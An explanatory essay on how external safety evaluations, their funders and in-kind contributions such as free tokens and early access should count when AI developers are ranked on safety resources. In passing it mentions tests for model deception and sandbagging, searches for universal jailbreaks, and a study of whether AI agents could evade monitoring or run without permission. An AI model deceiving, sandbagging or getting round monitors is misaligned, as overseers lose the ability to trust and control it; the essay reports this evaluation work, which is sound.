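# How external evaluations should count when AI developers' safety resources are compared

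## What is being compared when developers are ranked on safety resources?

Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do some of their safety testing themselves and also let outsiders examine their models. An external evaluation is an assessment of a developer's model, safeguards or claims about risk by people the developer does not employ. The evaluators include nonprofits, commercial testing firms and government institutes. Some charge the developer, while others are funded by donations or taxes and charge nothing. Several groups also rank developers on safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, gives nine developers school-style grades. Another nonprofit, SaferAI, rates developers' written safety policies.

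Two developers, A and B, release equally capable models in the same month. Outside experts run the same tests equally well on both models and find the same few problems. A pays $2 million for its tests. B pays nothing, because a charity uses donations to run half of B's tests and a government institute runs the rest. Which developer invested more in safety?

Developer A spent $2 million more than the other developer. But the test results don't distinguish the two, and as far as the tests can show, the public is as safe with one model as with the other. This case is only slightly idealised. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its outside testers for their time, while OpenAI named three evaluators, two of them government bodies, with which it has no financial ties.

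### Inputs, practices and results

Safety resourcing is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer devotes to making its models safe and testing that they are. These inputs are distinct from the developer's practices, such as whether a particular test took place, and from results, such as whether the risk from the model fell. A and B differ on inputs but are equal on practices and results.

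Even the difference in inputs is uncertain. B may have spent the $2 million it saved on a larger in-house safety team, which would make the two developers equal again, or on advertising, which would not. Nobody outside B can tell without seeing its budget. The free tests also used some of B's resources. B's staff had to set up access for the evaluators and answer their questions, and the evaluators' use of the model took up computing power. OpenAI, for instance, gives all its outside assessors API credits (permission to run its models without the usual charge) as they need them.

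Published rankings mix inputs, practices and results. Among the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index, one covers the funding, mentorship and model access a developer gives independent safety researchers, which is mostly an input. Another covers whether unaffiliated experts got meaningful access to a model before its release, which is a practice. A third group consists of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which the institute places in a domain it describes as covering demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes. Grading all of this together is reasonable for a general verdict on how responsibly a company behaves, but it can mislead readers who take that verdict as a measure of how much the company invests.

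Results are the hardest of these to observe. The institute itself warns that benchmark scores are a floor, since they miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. An evaluation lowers risk only when somebody acts on it, for example by repairing a safeguard that the evaluators broke. So a developer can pay for a great deal of testing and publish it without making the model much safer.

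### The kinds of external evaluation

Four evaluators come up repeatedly. METR is a nonprofit that measures AI systems' ability to carry out long tasks on their own and assesses developers' claims about the resulting risks. Apollo Research is a company that tests whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body whose mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of what frontier models can do. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

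They and a dozen or so smaller organisations do a few kinds of work. The most familiar is testing models before release. Apollo Research had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and tested it for strategic deception and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the same model's biological capabilities.

A reviewer of a developer's risk report may never use the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes the procedure in its guidance on third-party assessment. The developer gives the reviewer a claim, such as that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, and the evidence and assumptions behind it. The reviewer checks the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion. Typical faults are circular arguments, selective use of favourable data, and treating a failure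 to find a danger as proof that the danger is absent. The reviewer can find bad arguments that testing alone would miss, but depends on the documents the developer supplies.

In commissioned red-teaming, a developer asks outside testers to try to make its model misbehave. Gray Swan and FAR.AI did this for GPT-5.5 by searching for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests.

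Government testing shares techniques with the other kinds but differs in that state evaluators can draw on national-security expertise that a private firm may lack. For GPT-5.5, CAISI and the UK institute both tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities as well as safeguards. OpenAI also gave the UK institute prototype safeguards and unpublished details of its monitoring system, so that the institute could attack them harder than an ordinary user could.

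These jobs vary widely in size. The AI Security Institute has described three tiers of its own work. The lightest is automated testing, which takes a few days, or a week or two with quality checks and a write-up. The heaviest takes several weeks and involves full red-teaming by domain experts, sometimes with studies of how much a model helps human volunteers at a task. A ranking that records only whether a government institute tested a model would score both the same.

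External evaluations also differ in purpose. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes evaluators who check a developer's work, or test the model by their own methods, from evaluators who supplement the developer's staff. A developer uses the second kind when it lacks the expertise for a specialised test or is short of staff during a busy period. The Forum acknowledges that this work is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding capacity. Meta's account of its testers, for example, names Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design for help with threat modelling, experimental design and the interpretation of results in biosecurity, which reads much like the job of an in-house biosecurity team. A long list of outside partners may mean that a developer invites scrutiny or that it has few specialists of its own.

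### What developers publish about their own resources

To settle which it is, we would want to know how many people each developer employs on safety and how much it spends on them. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent all nine developers a survey that invited them to list their technical safety teams, say whether each team worked on immediate product safety or longer-term research, and give an approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff, counting each person once. Five developers returned the survey, and only one of them, the Chinese developer Z.ai, gave a number. It wrote "10+" for a team that works on product safety, such as filters and jailbreak prevention.

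OpenAI answered the same question by naming two leaders and eight subteams or projects. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards groups "and more", and Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind's column in the published answers has no entry for the question. All four know roughly how many people they employ, so leaving out a headcount is a choice, though not necessarily a sinister one. A company in which many engineers spend part of their week on safety could fairly say that any single number would mislead.

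When the leading labs declined to give the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson staff figures, she had Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Her March 2026 column, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 such people out of more than 11,000, or a little over 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the figures were too low, but none offered better ones. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the true number and that safety runs through all its key teams.

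The objection has some force, since Glass.ai could see only what people put online. But the firm also deliberately erred toward overcounting by including fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. So even the most detailed estimate of in-house effort includes some external work.

Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an outside estimate of the whole technical AI safety field, puts the total at about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide, with 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is hard to reconcile with the eight subteams and projects the company listed a year later, since 15 people would be fewer than two for each. The team grew quickly, the estimate was too low, or, most likely, both. The estimate seems too weak a basis for a ranking, and so do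 the other attempts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which tried to measure safety's share of the labs' research, warns that the link between what it measured and the quantity of interest is dubious.

Figures for computing power are even scarcer. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research under a new "Superalignment" team, but within a year the team no longer existed. The pledge was at least a share of a known total, which is the kind of figure a comparison needs. The totals are now easier to find. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026. Safety research could account for 1% of that, about $90 million, or 20%, about $1.8 billion, so the total does little for a comparison of safety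 resources until someone supplies the share.

Developers are more willing to publish what they give away. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute about a $2 million grant programme for research on AI and mental health. It also pointed to the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit arm, which has committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. OpenAI did not say in that answer how the money is split between the two areas, and it is debatable whether a foundation's grants should count towards the developer's own total.

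Outsiders can fill some gaps with public information. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, publishes *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases covering the companies' revenue, funding, staff and computing power. Epoch AI also found from job advertisements that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Sales jobs are easy to recognise from their titles, but safety researchers often share the title "member of technical staff" with many of their colleagues, which is one reason Glass.ai had to search so broadly.

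Better headcounts would still not show what those people achieve. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. She offers this as a sign of how little labour goes into celebrated projects, but it is also a reason not to infer results from headcount.

### Why visible tests stand in for missing figures

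External evaluations, by contrast, leave a public record. A developer usually reports them in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its testing and safeguards, and the evaluator may publish its own account. Anyone compiling a ranking can check who ran the test and what was tested. The Future of Life Institute says it designed its index's indicators around what companies disclose, and it gives spending on the security of model weights as an example of something important that it could not assess. To explain OpenAI's lead in the index's risk-assessment domain, it cites a broader set of evaluations and "diverse engagement with external testing".

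That is a reasonable judgement about practices, but using it as a guide to resources assumes that developers with more visible outside testing also put more of their own money, people and computing power into safety. With only five survey responses, there is little evidence to test that assumption.

| Developer | Answer on technical safety staff | Outside organisations named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams or projects, no number | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute, METR (early access only), Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI |
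| Anthropic | Four groups "and more", no number | UK AI Security Institute, with a pointer to its system cards |
| Google DeepMind | No entry | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | Two teams, no number | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design |
| Z.ai | "10+" | None |

No developer in the table both gave a staff number and commissioned outside tests, so readers can't compare the two for any one company. Only one developer gave a staff number, and four others commissioned tests.

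The list of names is also partly outside the developer's control. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it was short of capacity and was already running a longer-term pilot with OpenAI. If METR had had more staff free that month, OpenAI's record would have gained an evaluation without OpenAI spending any more on safety, beyond what it needed to host the evaluation.

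## Who carries out external evaluations, and who bears the cost?

Every external evaluation has a performer, which does the work, and one or more funders, which provide the money or other resources. A developer that hires a testing firm is the funder. METR takes no money from AI companies, so OpenAI could not have solved METR's staff shortage by paying it. When METR tests a model, its donors pay the researchers' salaries, and the developer makes in-kind (non-monetary) contributions, such as free use of the model, early access or its employees' time. The mix of funders differs from one evaluator to the next.

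### METR and its donors

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research institute RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

METR now lists a much wider range of supporters, including pooled funds that collect money from many donors, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The UK AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator, is also a supporter, so adding the two organizations' budgets together could count some of the same money twice.

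A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which METR advises on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, expected that in August 2026 the office would become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI. METR therefore works for a regulator of the companies it tests, and British and European taxpayers bear some of METR's costs.

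METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Without that rule, a developer's senior staff could personally pay for METR's work, and it would be hard to say whether the developer had funded it.

METR's fundraising has grown quickly. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times the $15 million. Commitments are promises that donors often spread over several years, so the $71 million is not an annual budget.

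The only annual figures come from a profile in Impala's database of nonprofits, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, which lists METR's revenue as $13.6 million and its expenses as $8.2 million, and dates them to 2025. The date may be wrong. The year's surplus of $5.4 million equals METR's net assets, so METR started that year with almost nothing. That would fit 2024 better, since METR announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit. Either way, the new commitments would cover more than eight years of spending at that rate, so METR must be planning to grow a great deal.

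To compare developers, we would need to know how much METR spent on each developer's models. We can't work this out from METR's spending totals, because METR does many other things. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), from March to June of that year METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, and published a *Frontier Risk Report* on whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. But it also released software for running large-scale evaluations, studied how well monitoring works, and surveyed how far AI has automated software engineering.

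We could count the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as work on OpenAI and split the cost of the *Frontier Risk Report* equally among four developers. The software is harder to assign, because METR and others will use it to test models from every developer, including some that don't exist yet. Any division of METR's budget among developers would therefore depend on the convention chosen for shared costs.

### Apollo Research's investors, grants and fees

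Apollo Research has moved away from the donor model. It used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that provides a legal home for someone else's project. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its investors but commits to a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit.

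The new company, Apollo Research, raised its first round of investment to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents, and has set up a separate team for them. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and about ten other investors joined. Philanthropists will continue to fund part of Apollo's research and governance. One existing board seat and one planned seat are for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first.

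Investors may be paying for the tests Apollo Research runs on a developer's model if the evaluation side of the business loses money, but fees and grants could also cover the cost. The firm's product team is giving priority to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, so a developer could pay Apollo Research for an evaluation and also buy its monitoring software. A single figure for payments to the firm would mix the two.

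Donors may also have paid for some of what developers now buy. The new company bought intellectual property from the old nonprofit at a price assessed by an outside valuation firm. That property probably included methods for testing whether models scheme, which charitable money would have helped to develop. A developer that hires Apollo Research today would benefit from those methods, and its fee may or may not cover part of the original cost.

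There is good evidence that Apollo Research charges some developers, but no amounts are available. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Google DeepMind says that it pays its testers. OpenAI listed Apollo Research among the evaluators with which it has no governance ties, but not among those with which it has no financial ties. Meta did not describe its arrangement. If Apollo Research charged all three the same fee, the payments would not affect a ranking of the three, but the fees may have differed, as the tests may have differed in size.

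### Government institutes, contractors and bounty hunters

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. A government institute's budget is an even worse guide than METR's to what it spends on one developer, because its tests vary so much in size. Suppose a specialist costs an institute $4,000 a week. An automated test that takes two specialists a week costs $8,000 in staff time, while a full red-teaming exercise that takes six specialists four weeks costs $96,000. Two developers could each report one government test even though one received twelve times as much free labour as the other.

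SecureBio and Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, both worked on GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark. Neither is on OpenAI's list of evaluators without financial ties, so OpenAI probably paid them or supported them in some other way. The consultancy Deloitte was among the others that helped Meta. Meta did not say whether it paid Deloitte, but it probably did.

Developers can also fund evaluations jointly. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial of whether novices do better at laboratory work relevant to biological threats with language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, than with the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, coordinated the trial and paid part of its cost. Some of that money presumably came from its members, but a reader cannot tell how much came from Google.

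Bug bounties give the clearest prices for outside safety work. The Future of Life Institute collected the terms for each developer. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak through a private programme. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biological questions with a single jailbreak, with smaller discretionary rewards for partial success. Google pays up to $20,000 under its standard scale for flaws in its AI products. Meta pays up to $30,000, but its programme covers privacy and security problems such as the extraction of training data. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour.

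These maximum rewards are a poor guide to spending, because a developer pays only for successful attempts. Suppose 50 people each spend 20 hours attacking a safeguard and nobody gets through. The developer has received 1,000 hours of testing and useful evidence that the safeguard works, but it owes no rewards, so the testers have worked unpaid. Under the same rules, a developer with strong safeguards would spend less on bounties than one with weak safeguards.

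### What developers say about payment

The Future of Life Institute's survey asked developers about their ties to the evaluators of a named model. The table combines their answers with the institute's notes on each model's system card.

| Developer and model | Evaluators | Who paid | What remains unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI; METR had early access only | OpenAI offers to pay every assessor; it reports no financial ties with CAISI, the UK institute or METR | Which of the others accepted payment, the sums, the value of the credits |
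| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | No statement; presumably British taxpayers | Financial ties, credits, length of access |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis, possibly others | Google DeepMind pays testers for their time | The sums, a complete list of testers, the value of free model use |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | No statement; presumably Meta in at least some cases | Financial ties, sums, length of access |

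OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, and that some decline because of their organisation's philosophy. The compensation can be a direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. OpenAI also says payment never depends on the results. METR's rules would require it to refuse any fee OpenAI offered.

A developer therefore does not fully control how much it spends on external evaluations. Two developers might each offer $300,000 to any evaluator that tests their models. If a commercial firm tests one developer's models and accepts the money, while METR tests the other's and declines it, the first developer spends $300,000 more, even though both were equally willing to pay. An offer is some evidence of a developer's attitude, but a measure of resources should not count money the developer kept.

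Google DeepMind says that it checks each tester's independence, including governance ties and commercial dependence, and has measures to keep payments from depending on the conclusions. Its answer on cost is the most direct of the four because it states that it paid testers. It gives no sum, so the total could be anything from a few small contracts to a substantial budget.

The UK AI Security Institute, the only evaluator Anthropic named, tested Claude Opus 4.7 for signs of misalignment and for cyber capabilities. If the institute charged nothing, Anthropic may have paid no fees for outside tests of that model.

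But Anthropic received a good deal of free outside work that the table leaves out, because the survey covered only tests of one model before its release. Between March and May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, an account of an attempt to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's donors paid the salary costs. Anthropic contributed access and information, but neither party has published what this cost.

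Meta gave no information about payment. It probably spent money on the evaluators it listed, because several are commercial firms. But without figures, we can't say whether Meta spent more on external evaluators than Google DeepMind did.

### What is free model use worth?

An evaluator that accepts no money usually still accepts free tokens, the small pieces of text developers use to measure and bill model use. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, companies gave METR credits for evaluation research before it had formal arrangements with any of them. METR now says it uses a significant number of free tokens.

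There are at least three ways to value the tokens a developer gives to external evaluators. The list price is what an ordinary customer would pay for them. The marginal cost is the extra amount the developer spends to provide them, mostly on electricity and computing equipment. Forgone revenue is the income the developer loses by giving them away.

Suppose an evaluator uses 60 billion free tokens from a model that sells for $10 per million tokens and costs the developer $3 per million to serve. The gift has a list price of $600,000 and a marginal cost of $180,000. The forgone revenue depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the evaluator could not have afforded the tokens and the developer had idle computers, the forgone revenue is zero. If the developer was short of computing power and had to turn away paying customers, it may have lost the whole $600,000.

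The $600,000 in that example matches a real gift. In March 2026, thieves used up credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) reported that the credits would have been worth approximately $600,000. It didn't explain the calculation, but the account was for models on general sale, so the figure is probably based on the developer's public prices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* likewise treated the sum as the credits' commercial value, not as a direct financial loss.

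The $600,000 in credits that the thieves used over about three weeks is a lot of money next to the cost of an evaluator's staff. If a researcher costs METR $400,000 a year, three weeks of their time costs about $23,000, so METR could have employed 26 researchers for those three weeks with the same money. In an evaluation that runs models heavily, the free tokens could therefore be worth more at list price than all the staff's salaries combined.

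METR said that it was slow to notice the theft partly because its evaluations and experiments normally use large volumes of tokens, and that it had no natural ceiling on its use because it wasn't paying. Both remarks suggest that its legitimate use is large, but they don't give an amount. We should not conclude that METR itself uses $600,000 of tokens every three weeks, which would come to more than $10 million a year, above the total expenses in the Impala profile.

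In this episode, counting the credits that the evaluator used would add $600,000 to the developer's safety resources for tokens that did nothing for safety. Counting credits granted would be no better, since a developer could grant millions knowing that the evaluator would never use them. A sensible count would include only tokens used in evaluations, which the evaluator is best placed to record.

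Which of the three values to use depends on what we want to know. The list price is the right estimate of how much METR's donors saved on any tokens that METR would otherwise have bought. To estimate how much a developer gave up, we should use the marginal cost when the developer has spare capacity, and forgone revenue when it doesn't. Valuing gifts at list price also favours developers that charge more. If two developers each give away 10 billion tokens and one charges twice as much, that developer would look twice as generous, even if serving the tokens cost them both the same.

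Outsiders can look up list prices, but a developer's marginal cost is a commercial secret, and forgone revenue is partly guesswork even for the developer. Outsiders can therefore only treat the list price as an upper limit on what the tokens cost the developer. According to their survey answers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers but still capped their use, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added that the limits could depend on technical feasibility. The caps may reflect scarce computing power, in which case the true cost would be nearer to the list price, but they could also be there for security or to keep the service stable.

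### Tokens for testing and tokens for everything else

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that neither it nor its assessors consider credits a financial incentive, because OpenAI grants them for evaluations and the assessors mainly use them for that. This is why OpenAI could report no financial ties with METR while giving METR free tokens.

The argument is convincing for tokens that an evaluator spends on testing OpenAI's own models. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, just as a laboratory needs a car for a crash test, and we would not normally call that car a donation from the carmaker. The tokens are still a cost of the evaluation, and the developer bears it.

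METR describes a broader use of free tokens, which covers evaluations, research and engineering. When METR's engineers use a developer's free tokens to write software, the developer saves METR an ordinary business expense, and METR may later use that software to test a competitor's models. These tokens are much closer to a donation. They make METR's overall budget go further, so they should be counted with grants rather than as part of the cost of testing any particular model.

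A count of evaluations can leave out contributions of access and tokens. METR lists xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have given it both. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing before release in the system card for xAI's Grok 4.1. Both can be true if METR used xAI's tokens for research or to test models already on sale. In that case, xAI gave something of value to independent work, though it may have been small, and a table of pre-release tests would not include it.

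We have a figure for one of these gifts only because of a theft, and METR's ordinary practice helps to explain why such figures are so rare. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to closely restricted even within the organisation. METR applies these levels to information about funding and its relationships with AI companies, as well as to access to unreleased models. It has good reasons to keep some of this private, since a developer might not want competitors to know that it is testing a new model. But this confidentiality can also hide what the developer contributed.

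### Early access, staff time and delay

Early access is harder to value than tokens because what evaluators receive is often not for sale. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI and Meta also gave some of their evaluators "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. These models have no list price, and no responsible developer would sell one to the public. So it makes more sense to ask what the developer spent on preparing the model, setting up access and keeping it secure.

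Early access also creates costs for the evaluator. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames. It has hired a head of security, plans to hire a full-time security engineer and has bought more help from outside consultants. It needs much of this security because it holds developers' secrets, and its donors pay for it. If we credit a developer with the full value of early access, we should also consider what that access costs the evaluator.

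Developers also contribute their employees' time. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing whether an AI model could disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents. METR paid the researcher's salary, but Anthropic's engineers presumably had to arrange the access, explain the systems and deal with the weaknesses the researcher found. The time they spent hosting the researcher is a cost of the external evaluation, whereas repairing the weaknesses would count as safety spending whoever found them.

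Other staff costs arise after the testing. OpenAI reviews what evaluators plan to publish about their work before a model's release, and asks them to check the facts in its own summaries. Google DeepMind investigates each tester's independence. Some of this work protects the developer more than the public, since the review before publication is partly meant to protect trade secrets. An accountant could reasonably count only the hours that help evaluators do their work and exclude those spent protecting the company.

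Staff time may become a larger part of the total cost. In late September and October 2026, Apollo Research proposed "embedded" evaluations, in which evaluators would have deep access to a developer for long periods. The developer's staff would then be supporting outsiders for months at a time, even if a charity or a government paid the evaluators' salaries.

A developer's largest contribution to an external evaluation could be delaying a release. Suppose a new model would add $5 million a day to a developer's sales. If the developer holds the model back for two weeks so that outsiders can finish their tests, it gives up $70 million in sales, far more than it would plausibly spend on tokens or fees. It may recover some of that later if customers wait, but some may go to a competitor instead.

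Time for external testing does not necessarily delay a release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their evaluators' longest period of continuous access was between two and three weeks. A developer needs time before a release for its own tests and preparations, and evaluators who work during the same weeks may not postpone anything. OpenAI also said that the external tests of GPT-5.5 ended after the model was in broad use within the company, so its employees did not have to wait for the evaluators before using it. Meta completed its external tests before broad internal use, so it may have lost some of its engineers' productivity as well as sales. The survey asked how long evaluators had access, which does not show whether a developer postponed a release for them.

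## How do existing rankings credit external evaluations?

Developers and evaluators publish so few cost figures that anyone ranking developers has to credit something other than spending. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the best example to study because the institute publishes its definitions, much of the evidence it gave its judges, and the developers' survey answers.

### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

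For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They gave the evidence to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance. Each expert gave every developer a letter grade in each of the domains closest to their own field. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades within each domain. A developer's overall score was the average of its six domain scores.

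The indicators in this system are headings for evidence and have no scores of their own. The experts decide how much each indicator matters, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much external testing added to a developer's grade.

We can roughly estimate how much external evaluations count by assuming that every expert weighted the indicators equally. The Risk Assessment domain has six indicators. Three concern the developer's own tests, and the other three are pre-deployment external testing, independent review and bug bounties. The three external indicators would make up half of the domain and a twelfth of the overall score. Pre-deployment external testing alone would make up one thirty-sixth of the overall score. Support for outside safety research would count for more, at one twenty-fourth, only because its domain has four indicators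 instead of six.

### What the definitions reward

Under "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing", the institute asks whether a developer lets outsiders assess its model before public release, and how independently those outsiders work. It divides independence into institutional affiliation, control over methods, autonomy of access and freedom to publish. The experts are meant to judge how comprehensive the evaluations were, how deep the evaluators' access was and how much autonomy they had. The institute also collects evidence on how evaluators were compensated, but treats it as a sign of independence, not of effort.

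Under "Independent Review of Safety Evaluations", the institute asks whether the developer commissions third-party experts to verify the accuracy and integrity of its internal tests for dangerous capabilities, and to assess the tests' quality and the developer's interpretation of the results. It also considers how much data the reviewers could see and whether they published their findings unredacted.

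Money counts more directly in "Supporting External Safety Research", part of the Existential Safety domain. It covers how far companies invest in outside research through mentoring, grants, subsidised model use and deep access to models. The evidence includes some dollar amounts. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. Google DeepMind's research fund distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. Anthropic usually gives $1,000 in API credits to each researcher it accepts, and OpenAI gives up to $1,000.

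Even for this indicator, a developer can earn credit without spending much. The institute notes that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral give researchers "de facto" deep access by releasing models that anyone can download. These companies probably had commercial reasons to release them. The institute gives only two reasons why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the other developers in the domain: their own research and their support for outside researchers. But the grades of those three did not follow the sums of money in the evidence. Google DeepMind, with the only annual budget in the evidence, got a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+.

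Bug bounties are the only external indicator in Risk Assessment whose evidence includes prices, but advertised rewards are a poor measure of spending.

### How much did external testing help OpenAI?

The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment partly to its external testing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that domain.

The published overall scores help estimate how large OpenAI's lead on Risk Assessment could be. The institute seems to round down, since Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 earned a C+ and not a B-, which is worth 2.7. (OpenAI's 2.28 is likewise a C in the scorecard, although one passage of the report calls it a C+, OpenAI's grade in the previous edition.) If the institute rounds domain scores the same way, all three developers scored at least 2.3 and less than 2.7 on Risk Assessment. OpenAI's lead there would then be under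 0.4 points and add less than 0.07 to its overall score, which is 0.38 below Anthropic's.

External testing helped OpenAI get a favourable headline but barely affected the order at the top of the ranking. It could matter more lower in the ranking. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, and both got an F for Risk Assessment. If a single expert had raised Alibaba Cloud's F to a D-, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.016, probably putting it ahead of Z.ai.

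The experts had OpenAI's statement that three of its eight outside organisations take no money from it, but the definition included no instruction to give free evaluations less credit. This omission is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether outsiders examined the model, since a government's test can be as thorough as one that OpenAI pays for.

Anthropic named only the UK institute, and reviewers noted Anthropic's "minimal external footprint". But the UK institute's cyber and misalignment tests of Claude Opus 4.7 were quite different from each other, and for the misalignment tests it had full access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering). Anthropic's survey answer mentioned only the cyber tests and referred to its system card for the rest. Staff at the Future of Life Institute added the misalignment tests to the evidence, but a count of organisations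 would still show one for Anthropic and eight for OpenAI.

The evidence also omits how many people worked on each organisation's tests and for how many hours, though it describes what the evaluators tested and what access they had. Developers that want a better grade therefore have a reason to add another evaluator, even when a longer engagement with an existing one would find more problems.

### What changed in the 2026 survey

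In 2025, one of the index's reviewers criticised "minimal overall investment" in third-party evaluation. The evidence sheet on pre-deployment testing in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition covered the evaluators, their access, their freedom to publish and, for some developers, whether the evaluators finished before the model was in broad internal use. It did not show how much any developer had invested, and it recorded payment only for Google DeepMind, which compensated its evaluators for their time.

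In 2026 the Future of Life Institute changed two survey questions. Question 17 asks developers which organisations tested the model before release, and question 18 asks about each organisation's relationship with the developer, including financial ties, governance ties (such as a seat on the other's board) and material commercial dependency, which roughly means that the evaluator relies on the developer for a significant part of its business. The institute says the change lets it record all external evaluation while assessing independence separately. This is an improvement, because paid tests should still count as tests, and readers can decide how much to trust them.

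But question 17, as printed in the index's appendix, still asks about "independent" organisations and defines them as having no financial or governance ties to the developer. A developer that followed this wording strictly would leave out every evaluator it paid, and would have little to report under question 18. The printed text may be left over from the previous edition, since it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the models in question, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind did not take the definition literally, since it named testers although it pays for evaluations.

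Of the four developers that reported external testing, only OpenAI grouped its evaluators by their relationship to the company, which gave the experts enough detail to assess the evaluators' independence separately.

OpenAI's answer also shows that "financial tie" needs a definition. OpenAI listed the UK AI Security Institute as an evaluator with no financial ties, although OpenAI had committed $7.5 million to a research fund that the institute created. The money is meant for independent researchers, not for testing OpenAI's models, so the answer is defensible, but another developer could reasonably report the same kind of donation as a tie.

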